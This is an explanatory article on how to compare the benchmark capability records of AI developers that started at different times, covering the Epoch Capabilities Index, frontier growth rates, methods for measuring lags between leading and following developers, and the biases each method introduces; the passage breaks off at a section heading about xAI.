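# Comparing the AI capability records of developers that started at different times

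## What is a capability record, and when does it begin?

A developer's capability record is the benchmark scores of its AI models, listed in date order. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Developers release new models every few months, and both they and outside testers score the models on these tasks. Researchers, investors and governments compare the records to judge who leads, by how much, and whether anyone is catching up. The companies that build large AI models started at different times, OpenAI in 2015 and both xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023.

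### Why one benchmark cannot cover a long record

A single benchmark would make the simplest record, but it rarely works for more than a year or two. Two models can differ greatly in ability and still both score 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or close to 100% on one that is too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, explains that a test can only rank models that fall in its middle range, and that models now pass through that range very quickly.

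When scores bunch together near the ceiling, researchers call the benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation by checking whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is larger than the noise expected from a test of that length. On a benchmark of 400 questions where the top model scores 95% and the fifth 92%, their saturation index is 0.86 out of 1, which they class as high. Their definition doesn't depend on human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often.

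A developer's scores can pass through the middle range of a benchmark in months. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and its fourth tier is the hardest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 88% on the tier's second version.

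Replacing saturated tests with harder ones keeps a ranking useful, but it interrupts the capability record because scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. In 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its index in two quick steps, dropping a saturated set of science questions called GPQA Diamond and adding new tests. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report on the change by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives two models' scores under each version. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 61 on the first version, 57 and 55 on the second, and 53 each on the third. The five-point difference disappeared in about a week, although neither model had changed.

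### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

A long record therefore needs a way to translate scores from one test into scores on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model. They assume that one number describes how capable a model is, and that two numbers describe a benchmark. The formula is:

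score(m, b) = σ( a_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% well above that point and towards 0% well below it. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

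The formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as in this example with four imaginary models and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Model P is old and has a score only on Easy, model S is new and has a score only on Hard, and models Q and R have scores on both.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | none |
| Q | 88% | 12% |
| R | 95% | 27% |
| S | none | 73% |

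We can work back from scores to capabilities by inverting the formula. Taking the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), undoes the sigmoid and gives a_b × (C_m − D_b). The log-odds are 0 for a score of 50%, about 1, 2 and 3 for 73%, 88% and 95%, and about −1 and −2 for 27% and 12%.

To fix the scale's zero and unit, we set Easy's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. P, Q and R then have capabilities of 0, 2 and 3. Hard has an unknown slope a and difficulty D. Q's score on Hard gives a × (2 − D) = −2, and R's gives a × (3 − D) = −1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = 1, so D = 4. Model S scored 73% on Hard, which means 1 × (C − 4) = 1, so its capability C is 5, five units above P on the same scale.

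The formula also estimates scores that nobody measured. S would get 99.3% on Easy, and a stronger model with a capability of 7 would get 99.9%. The difference is only about one question in 200 because Easy is saturated for both models.

The position of S depends heavily on Q and R, the two models that link the tests. If R had scored 22% on Hard instead of 27%, the slope of Hard would be about 0.73 and its difficulty about 4.7, and S would move from 5 to about 6.1 without being retested. The real index has many more links, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly for models whose own data have not changed. Meta's Llama 3-70B, for instance, has 119.1 points in an Epoch AI table that runs to December 2025 and 122.6 in one from September 2026.

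No set of numbers fits every real score exactly, so Ho and colleagues look for the set that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fitting starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests.

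The zero and the unit can still be chosen freely, as in the example. Ho and colleagues set them using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the result so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 "15% more capable", because a different zero would change that percentage. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 represents as much improvement as one from 140 to 150.

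One number cannot fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, the Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google DeepMind's models tended to show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. That is good enough for tracking broad progress, but less reassuring for comparing two developers with different specialities. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

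### How fast the frontier has moved

The frontier is the best score that any developer's model had reached by a given date. Its rate of rise is useful for judging how fast a single developer is improving. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new high between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the change in slope at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

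These figures are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the earlier rate fell mostly between 6 and 11 points a year and the later one between 13 and 18, while the date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues found the same April 2024 break using different units, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 in those units and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 points and their rates convert to roughly 8 and 16 points a year. But when they ran their method on synthetic data that contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. A break in the line is therefore a reason to look further, but weak evidence of acceleration by itself.

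Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted later results that had not been used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and all three were best described by giving reasoning models a separate trend line. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The fourth measure, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. The three that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their training. It is unclear how far the speed-up extends to other kinds of work.

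Using data to August 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rate of 14 points a year for frontier reasoning models and 6 for the non-reasoning models that preceded and overlapped with them. These rates differ from 15 and 8 partly because the two analyses estimate different things. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. A fit that forces its two lines to meet has to count that jump as part of the slope.

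Another common measure, the time horizon from the testing organisation METR, is expressed in time instead of abstract points. It is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

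Time horizons grow by doubling, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling. At that rate, a frontier rising 15 points a year would double its time horizon every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same pace for METR's original chart.

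The time horizon saturates too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but METR's uncertainty range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little left to establish its upper limit. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and in November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks.

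### Four meanings of the start

An AI developer's capability record could begin at any of at least four points: its founding, the first model it trained, the first model outsiders could use, or the first model with a score on the measure in question. The table gives each date for four developers, counting only language models. The last two columns use the extended data behind Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, which also lists METR's original time horizons.

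| Developer | Founded | First model trained | First public model | First ECI score | First time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | by June 2018 (GPT) | June 2018 (GPT) | January 2022 (InstructGPT, 104.6) | November 2019 (GPT-2, about 2 seconds) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | by December 2021 | March 2023 (Claude) | July 2023 (Claude 2, 119.2) | February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, 6 minutes) |
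| DeepSeek | July 2023 | by November 2023 | November 2023 (DeepSeek Coder) | November 2023 (DeepSeek Coder 33B, 92.7) | December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3, 18 minutes) |
| xAI | March 2023 | by November 2023 | November 2023 (Grok-1) | December 2024 (Grok-2, 130.4) | July 2025 (Grok 4, 110 minutes) |

The wait between founding and first score runs from four months for DeepSeek to six years for OpenAI. Part of this difference is real, since OpenAI spent its early years on other kinds of research, such as game-playing systems. Founding dates are also not firm starting points. xAI's founders registered the company in March 2023 and announced it that July. DeepSeek's staff already had experience when it was founded in July 2023, because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had worked on machine learning for years. Anthropic's founders brought experience from OpenAI.

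Training dates are the hardest to establish because companies seldom publish them. The table can only list them as "by" the month when a model or a paper about it appeared. The date of a first public model is easier to find, but it depends on what "public" means. OpenAI published the first GPT for researchers to download in 2018, opened a paid service in 2020, and reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022.

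A developer's first score depends on the testers as much as on the developer. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has at least four benchmark results, which helps explain why xAI's record on the index begins with Grok-2, more than a year after Grok-1. METR has limited staff and skips some releases. A change of method can also move the start of a record. The standard ECI leaves out models from before 2023, so OpenAI's record there begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 at 126 points. In the extended data, it begins 14 months earlier and more than 20 points lower. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a record built only from the new estimates omits OpenAI's first years.

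Developers' first scores are also among the least certain. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek Coder 33B is 65 to 105 points, and the index may underrate models that specialize in programming, as this one did. A developer's rate of progress measured from such a score is uncertain for the same reasons.

### Score gap, lag and rate

Three quantities describe how two records compare. In a hypothetical example, a leader's first scored model appears at the start of 2020 with 100 points, and the leader's best score then rises by 10 points a year. A follower's first scored model appears two years later with 90 points, and the follower's best score rises by 15 points a year.

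| Start of year | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 120 | 90 | 30 points | none on record |
| 2023 | 130 | 105 | 25 points | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 140 | 120 | 20 points | 2 years |
| 2025 | 150 | 135 | 15 points | 1.5 years |

The rate is the rise in score per unit of time on a stated scale. Here it is 10 points a year for the leader and 15 for the follower. The score gap is the difference between the two developers' scores on the same date. The lag is how long ago the leader first had the follower's current score. At the start of 2024 the follower has 120 points, which the leader had at the start of 2022, so the lag is two years.

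There is no lag to report for 2022, because the leader's record was never as low as 90. This happens with real developers. DeepSeek's first ECI score, 92.7, is lower than any of OpenAI's in the same data.

If the leader's score rises at a constant rate, the follower's lag equals the score gap divided by that rate, so a 20-point gap at 10 points a year is a lag of two years. The follower's own rate is not part of the calculation. The same gap can therefore mean very different lags. Five ECI points behind the frontier is about seven months at the pace before April 2024 and about four months at the pace since. Real scores rise in steps and contain error, so the lag also depends on how one computes it, including the rule for when two scores count as tied.

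The two imaginary developers can be compared in several ways. By calendar date, the follower in 2024 is 20 points and two years behind. Measured from each developer's first score, the two are level, because both reached 120 points after two years. By rate, the follower is improving 50% faster than the leader. All of these comparisons are accurate, so someone who wanted to praise or dismiss the follower could pick whichever suited. What can we conclude about two developers whose lines start at different dates and have different slopes?

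## How many months behind is one developer?

Calculating a lag requires only a dated record of the leader's scores that goes back far enough to include the follower's current score, so it works even if nobody agrees on when either developer started. Economists used the same method to compare countries that industrialized at different times.

### Lags between countries

*World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how far other countries trailed the United States in using technologies such as electricity, telephones and tractors. Shortages of kilowatt-hours and tractors are hard to compare directly because they come in different units, so the paper measures each lag in years. A country's lag in a given year is the number of years since the United States last used the technology as intensively as that country did. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in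 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

The leader's recorded figures rarely equal the follower's exactly, so Comin and colleagues draw a straight line between neighbouring records and read the date off it:

τ = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) × (X − U₀) / (U₁ − U₀)

The follower's lag at time t is t − τ, where τ is the estimated date when the leader reached the follower's level, X. Linear interpolation gives τ = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀)(X − U₀)/(U₁ − U₀), where U₀ is the leader's last recorded level at or below X, at date s₀, and U₁ is the leader's next recorded level, at date s₁. For example, suppose the leading country had 10 computers per 100 people in 1988 and 14 in 1990, and another country reached 13 in 2002. Then τ = 1988 + 2 × 3/4 = 1989.5, so the lag is 12.5 years.

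This method has two advantages that carry over to AI. Only the leader needs a long history, so we can estimate a lag for a company with two scored models. The scale used for the scores also has little effect on the lag. If we replaced every score with its logarithm, the leader would still have passed each level on the same date, and only the interpolation between records would shift a little.

As with DeepSeek's first ECI score, an exact lag can't be calculated when the leader's earliest recorded level is above the follower's. Comin and colleagues could only give a minimum lag for some African countries, because their incomes per person in 1950 were lower than that of the United States in 1600, when the American series begins. In 2002, many countries already used mobile phones more than the United States did, so their lags came out as zero.

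Comin and colleagues also tracked lags over time and found that Ireland's income per person was 56 years behind the American level in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000. In those 50 years Ireland made the gains that had taken the United States 93 years, from 1894 to 1987. A lag shrinks when the follower makes the same gains in less time than the leader took, even if the follower isn't rising faster than the leader is now. If a leader speeds up from 8 to 15 points a year and a follower repeats its path exactly one year later, the score gap grows from 8 points to 15 while the lag stays at 12 months.

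### Comparing two records day by day

Epoch AI used lags to compare American and Chinese models on the ECI, with data from January 2023 to December 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest score when they came out.
2. Drop the first model on each list (Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B), since the data begin in 2023 and these two were probably not at the true frontier.
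3. For each day, take the best Chinese score so far and find the last day on which the best American score was the same or lower. Scores within 1 point of each other count as the same.
4. Count the time between the two days, and average over all days.

Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, the time it took a Chinese model to match OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

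The 1-point margin in step 3 treats nearly equal scores as ties, which can change the measured lag by months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Epoch AI later scored it at 149.94. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, has a score of exactly 150. Without the tie rule, GLM-5.1 falls short of GPT-5 and is 8.0 months behind. With the rule, the two models tie, and the first American model clearly above GLM-5.1 is Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag is 4.6 months. The 0.06-point difference that would otherwise add 3.4 months is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

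A fixed margin still treats every score as equally reliable. For its 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI replaced the margin with a statistical test called a paired bootstrap. Each round of the test draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index to them, so each model's score varies slightly from round to round. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the rounds.

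The comparison has to be made within each round because errors in the index move models up and down together. Here are five imaginary rounds:

| Round | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 151 |
| 2 | 156 | 158 |
| 3 | 151 | 152 |
| 4 | 153 | 156 |
| 5 | 150 | 153 |

The follower's scores run from 149 to 156 and the leader's from 151 to 158. The leader scores higher in every round, even though the ranges overlap. For the same reason, a reader can't tell whether two models are tied just because the uncertainty ranges that Epoch AI publishes next to their scores overlap.

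Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months under this rule. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the same data gave six months. The stricter rule agrees better with the average score gap over the period, which was 8 points, or a little over six months of progress at the recent frontier rate of about 15 points a year. The four-month figure is shorter largely because the 5% rule defines a tie generously, counting a model as having caught up even if it loses to its rival in 95 rounds out of 100.

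All else equal, the bootstrap rule also makes a poorly measured follower look closer to the leader than a well measured one. A model with few benchmark results has a very uncertain score, so it wins more rounds by luck and ties more easily with stronger models.

### One release under several rules

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.60 points. GPT-5 had raised the frontier to 150.00 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it past Kimi K2.6's level, to 153.45, on 18 November 2025. Moonshot's release came 153 days later, a lag of 5.0 months.

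Other reasonable rules give other answers for the same model on the same day:

| Rule | Date matched | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 outscored | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| First frontier model with a higher score | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| The same, but scores within 1 point tie | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
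| The same, but scores within 2 points tie | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| The same, but scores within 3 points tie | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

The economists' straight-line interpolation suits electricity production, which rises a little every year, better than AI models, which arrive in jumps. No American model had 151.6 points on 24 September 2025, the interpolated date. But a laboratory's unreleased work probably improves between releases, so that date may be closer than a release date to when the leader's researchers reached that level.

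By 28 May, Moonshot had released no new model and its lag had grown from 5.0 months to 6.3. A follower's lag is counted from the date the leader passed the follower's best score, so it grows by one month every month and drops only when the follower releases a better model.

Moonshot's lag went through a full cycle between its last two models. Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with 148.22 points, a level that the frontier had passed with GPT-5 in August. Moonshot was 5.7 months behind that day and 8.4 months behind by 20 April, when Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to 5.0 months. The frontier had reached K2.6's level 103 days after K2.5's, and the two releases were 83 days apart, so Moonshot's lasting gain on the frontier was only 20 days. A comparison of the two companies on 19 April and again on 21 April would have shown a large improvement, most of which was the normal effect of a release.

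Headline figures often come from different parts of this cycle. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the strict rule to date 23 open-weight models that each beat all earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, but each is measured on the day of release, when the lag is lowest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible lag for Chinese models of up to nine months. A maximum like that probably falls just before a release, so it can't be compared with Epoch AI's averages, let alone with release-day lags.

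### Timing how long each level takes to match

The lag can also be measured one score level at a time, as Ihle (2026) did for open-weight models on 17 benchmarks, without combining them into an index. On most benchmarks, the thresholds are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 crossed many of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, Ihle counts that lag once.

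The simple rule can give the wrong gap because testers don't run every model. If the first model to cross a threshold wasn't tested, the measured gap starts or ends too late. Ihle therefore excluded thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and Ihle overruled some of them, always to include more data. About 110 measurements remained. Different exclusions could lead to a somewhat different result.

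Timing how long a follower takes to reach each score the leader reached can give a longer lag than Epoch AI's day-by-day method, even with perfect data. Suppose a leader reaches 120 points in month 0, 130 in month 8 and 140 in month 20, and a follower reaches 120 in month 10 and 130 in month 22. The follower took 10 months to match the first level and 14 to match the second, an average of 12. The day-by-day method measures how long ago the leader last had the follower's current score. That lag is only two months in month 10, because the leader was at 120 until month 8, and it grows to 14 months just before the follower's next release. The average over that year is eight months.

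Both averages are valid. The threshold method gives every score level equal weight and measures how long the follower took to reach it, while the day-by-day method gives every day equal weight, including the days just after a release, when the follower looks close. An October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI averaged over score levels and found that open-weight models trailed by 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3. It counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. Epoch AI's figure of four months for 2026 covers a different period and was averaged differently, so the small rise from 3.5 months is weak evidence that the lag grew.

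Ihle's main finding is that in May 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The likely reason is that public questions get into the training data of open-weight models more often, or that their developers do more tuning to score well on those questions. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half.

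Other factors may explain part of the difference. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's scores. Closed developers have also had some access to private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the organizers of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles test closed models by sending questions through the developers' own services. Both would inflate closed models' scores and make the lag look too long. The private and public benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks in the study's "reasoning" category are private, so some of what looks like an effect of secrecy could be a real weakness in reasoning.

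The threshold method also has a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that got lucky. On a 100-question test with a 50% threshold, a model that would answer 45% correctly in the long run has about an 18% chance of scoring 50 or more on a single attempt. If testers run three such closed models and one such open-weight model, there is about a 45% chance that at least one closed model crosses the threshold, compared with 18% for the open-weight model, even though all four are equally good. Testers usually do run more closed models, so the first closed model tends to cross too early, which makes the measured lag too long. An index that pools many benchmarks is less biased because a model is unlikely to be lucky on all of them.

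### Reading a date off the trend line

A third approach ignores individual rival models and compares each score with the frontier's trend. If a straight line describes the frontier's rise since April 2024, about 1.25 ECI points a month, each score corresponds to the date when the line reached it:

matched date = d₀ + (C − C₀) / r

C is the model's score, C₀ is the line's score on some known date d₀, and r is the rate at which the line rises. If the line rises 1.25 points a month and passes through GPT-5's 150 points on 7 August 2025, it was at 148.8 on 9 July, when xAI released Grok 4 with 147.4 points. Grok 4 was therefore 1.4 points below the line, a lag of 1.1 months.

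A calculation of this kind, using data through February 2026, gives the smallest and largest lag for each of eight developers. A negative lag means the developer was ahead of the line.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
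| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

Anthropic's smallest and largest lags fall in the same month because the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 cut the lag by about six months in a day. The range in each row mostly reflects how long a developer waited between releases and how big each release was. It is a poor guide to whether the developer was catching up with the frontier over the whole period.

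Meta's 19.5-month lag is an extreme case. It comes from the last month of the data, when Meta's best scored model was almost a year old. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scored at 155.1. The frontier had passed that level only on 5 February, which put Meta's lag at two months. Meta's researchers did not do 17 months of work in eight weeks, so the 19.5 months had measured the age of Meta's last scored model more than Meta's ability to build a new one.

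The choice of release date can also change the lag. Epoch AI lists two dates for Grok 3, 17 February 2025, when xAI presented it, and 9 April, when outside developers could use it through xAI's paid service. xAI's largest lag in the table, 11.5 months, falls in April, just before the later date. Using the February date would reduce it to about ten months.

A trend line can also put a developer behind a level that no developer has reached. OpenAI's largest lag is from September 2024, just before it released o1-preview. Its best model then was GPT-4o, with about 129 points, and the best model from any developer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130. Under a 1-point tie rule, OpenAI was level with the leader. But the trend line was at about 136, so the conversion puts OpenAI 5.7 months behind.

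The trend smooths over the jumps that make the day-by-day lag sensitive to a few hundredths of a point, and it can measure how far the leader is ahead of or behind its usual pace. But it depends on the frontier rising at a constant rate, so extending the line back past the April 2024 break makes older models look too close to each other in time.

### Different tests, different lags

The lag depends on both the rule and the tests that go into the scores. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, illustrate how much the choice of tests matters.

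The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April 2026. CAISI's scale works much like the ECI, but estimates a difficulty for each task and weights five areas equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

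The individual scores explain the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, where both models scored above 90%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two models would appear level on a collection of mostly public, nearly saturated tests, but months apart on one with more private or unsaturated tests. CAISI committed to its collection before it saw the results, which makes it harder to suspect that it picked the tests to suit an answer.

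*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in cyberattack skills alone by matching each open-weight model to the closed models that performed most like it. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on far fewer tests. A model with the necessary hacking skills might also stall in the network attack because it can't keep a long plan going.

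| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, strict rule | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, all areas | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber only | none given | about 4 months |

The CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 come from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. The index figures are yaroslavvb's. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged less than GLM-5.2 on that index, but more on AISI's short tasks and CAISI's overall scale. So the choice of test can change which of two followers is closer to the frontier, as well as how close it is.

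More recent measurements are closer to the upper end of the table. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Each of these measurements covers a single skill, though, so they can't be averaged with the four months for the general index.

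### Looking back and looking forward

All of these methods measure how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has now matched, but people who use the numbers often want to know when the follower will match today's leader.

The two questions have the same answer only if the follower gains the next points as fast as the leader did. If rates are steady, the lag depends on the leader's past rate, but the follower's wait to reach the leader's present score is the score gap divided by its own future rate. In the earlier example, the follower is 20 points and two years behind. It will reach the leader's present score in 16 months if it improves by 15 points a year, or in four years if it slows to 5 points a year. The leader will have improved by then, so reaching its present score isn't the same as overtaking it.

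The difference matters because governments and companies treat lags as time they can use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the argument and asks how large a lead would be enough, a question that nobody she met in Washington could answer clearly. A measured lag of seven months means that Chinese models are where American ones were seven months ago. If American companies paused, Chinese developers could take more or less than seven months to catch up, depending on how fast they improve, including whether they can still learn from American models during the pause.

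AISI similarly treats its lag of four to seven months as the time defenders have to prepare before dangerous hacking abilities become available in models that anyone can download. But it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far better at cyberattacks than their predecessors. A follower that took four months to match the model before the jump may need much longer to match the one after it.

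Why not simply measure the forward wait directly, by timing how long each leading model stays ahead? The trouble is that the most recent waits haven't finished. Here are Moonshot's, using Epoch AI's scores as of 28 May 2026:

| Frontier model | Score | Moonshot's wait to match it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.27 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.00 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.45 | 6.3 months so far |
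| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.72 | 5.5 months so far |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 155.89 | 3.7 months so far |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.22 | 1.1 months so far |

The last four waits in the column are unfinished, so their lengths are only minimums, and the steady decline down the column may not mean that waits are getting shorter. Treating the unfinished waits as complete would give an average of 5.7 months, but both completed waits were longer than eight months.

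Leaving out the unfinished waits doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a follower always has an equal chance of taking 4 or 12 months to match each new level, so the true average is 8 months. For levels the leader reached more than a year ago, all the waits have finished and the average is correctly 8. For levels reached six months ago, only the 4-month waits have finished, so the average is 4. A chart of finished waits by the leader's release date would show the lag halving in the past year, even though it hadn't changed.

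Ihle avoids this by placing each wait at the date when the follower ended it. A gap closed in January 2025 counts towards January 2025, however long ago it opened, so recent months are treated the same way as earlier ones. The drawback is that the estimate covers only gaps that have already closed. A single release can also end both a very old wait and a recent one. In Ihle's data, one measurement for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that.

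When patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers normally count each one's survival time as "at least this long". Unfinished waits can be treated the same way, and the median wait can be estimated once the follower has matched about half of the levels. For a follower with only two finished waits, like Moonshot, that estimate would still be very rough.

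## What happens if every developer is counted from its own start?

A lag gives a young company no credit for being young. A chart of elapsed time does. To make one, we choose an event that counts as zero for every developer, such as its founding, and subtract the date of that event from every date in its record:

elapsed time = calendar date − starting date

All the records then go on one chart, with elapsed time along the bottom instead of the year.

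Subtracting each developer's start date shifts its curve sideways without changing its shape. A developer that gains 15 points a year by the calendar still gains 15 points a year, but the shift can change which curve is on top.

Counting each developer from its own start is best for comparing how quickly organisations built themselves up. A new AI company has to hire researchers, obtain chips, gather data and write training software before it can release a competitive model. A calendar chart doesn't show that work, and places a two-year-old company below a ten-year-old one.

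### Two claims about xAI's age

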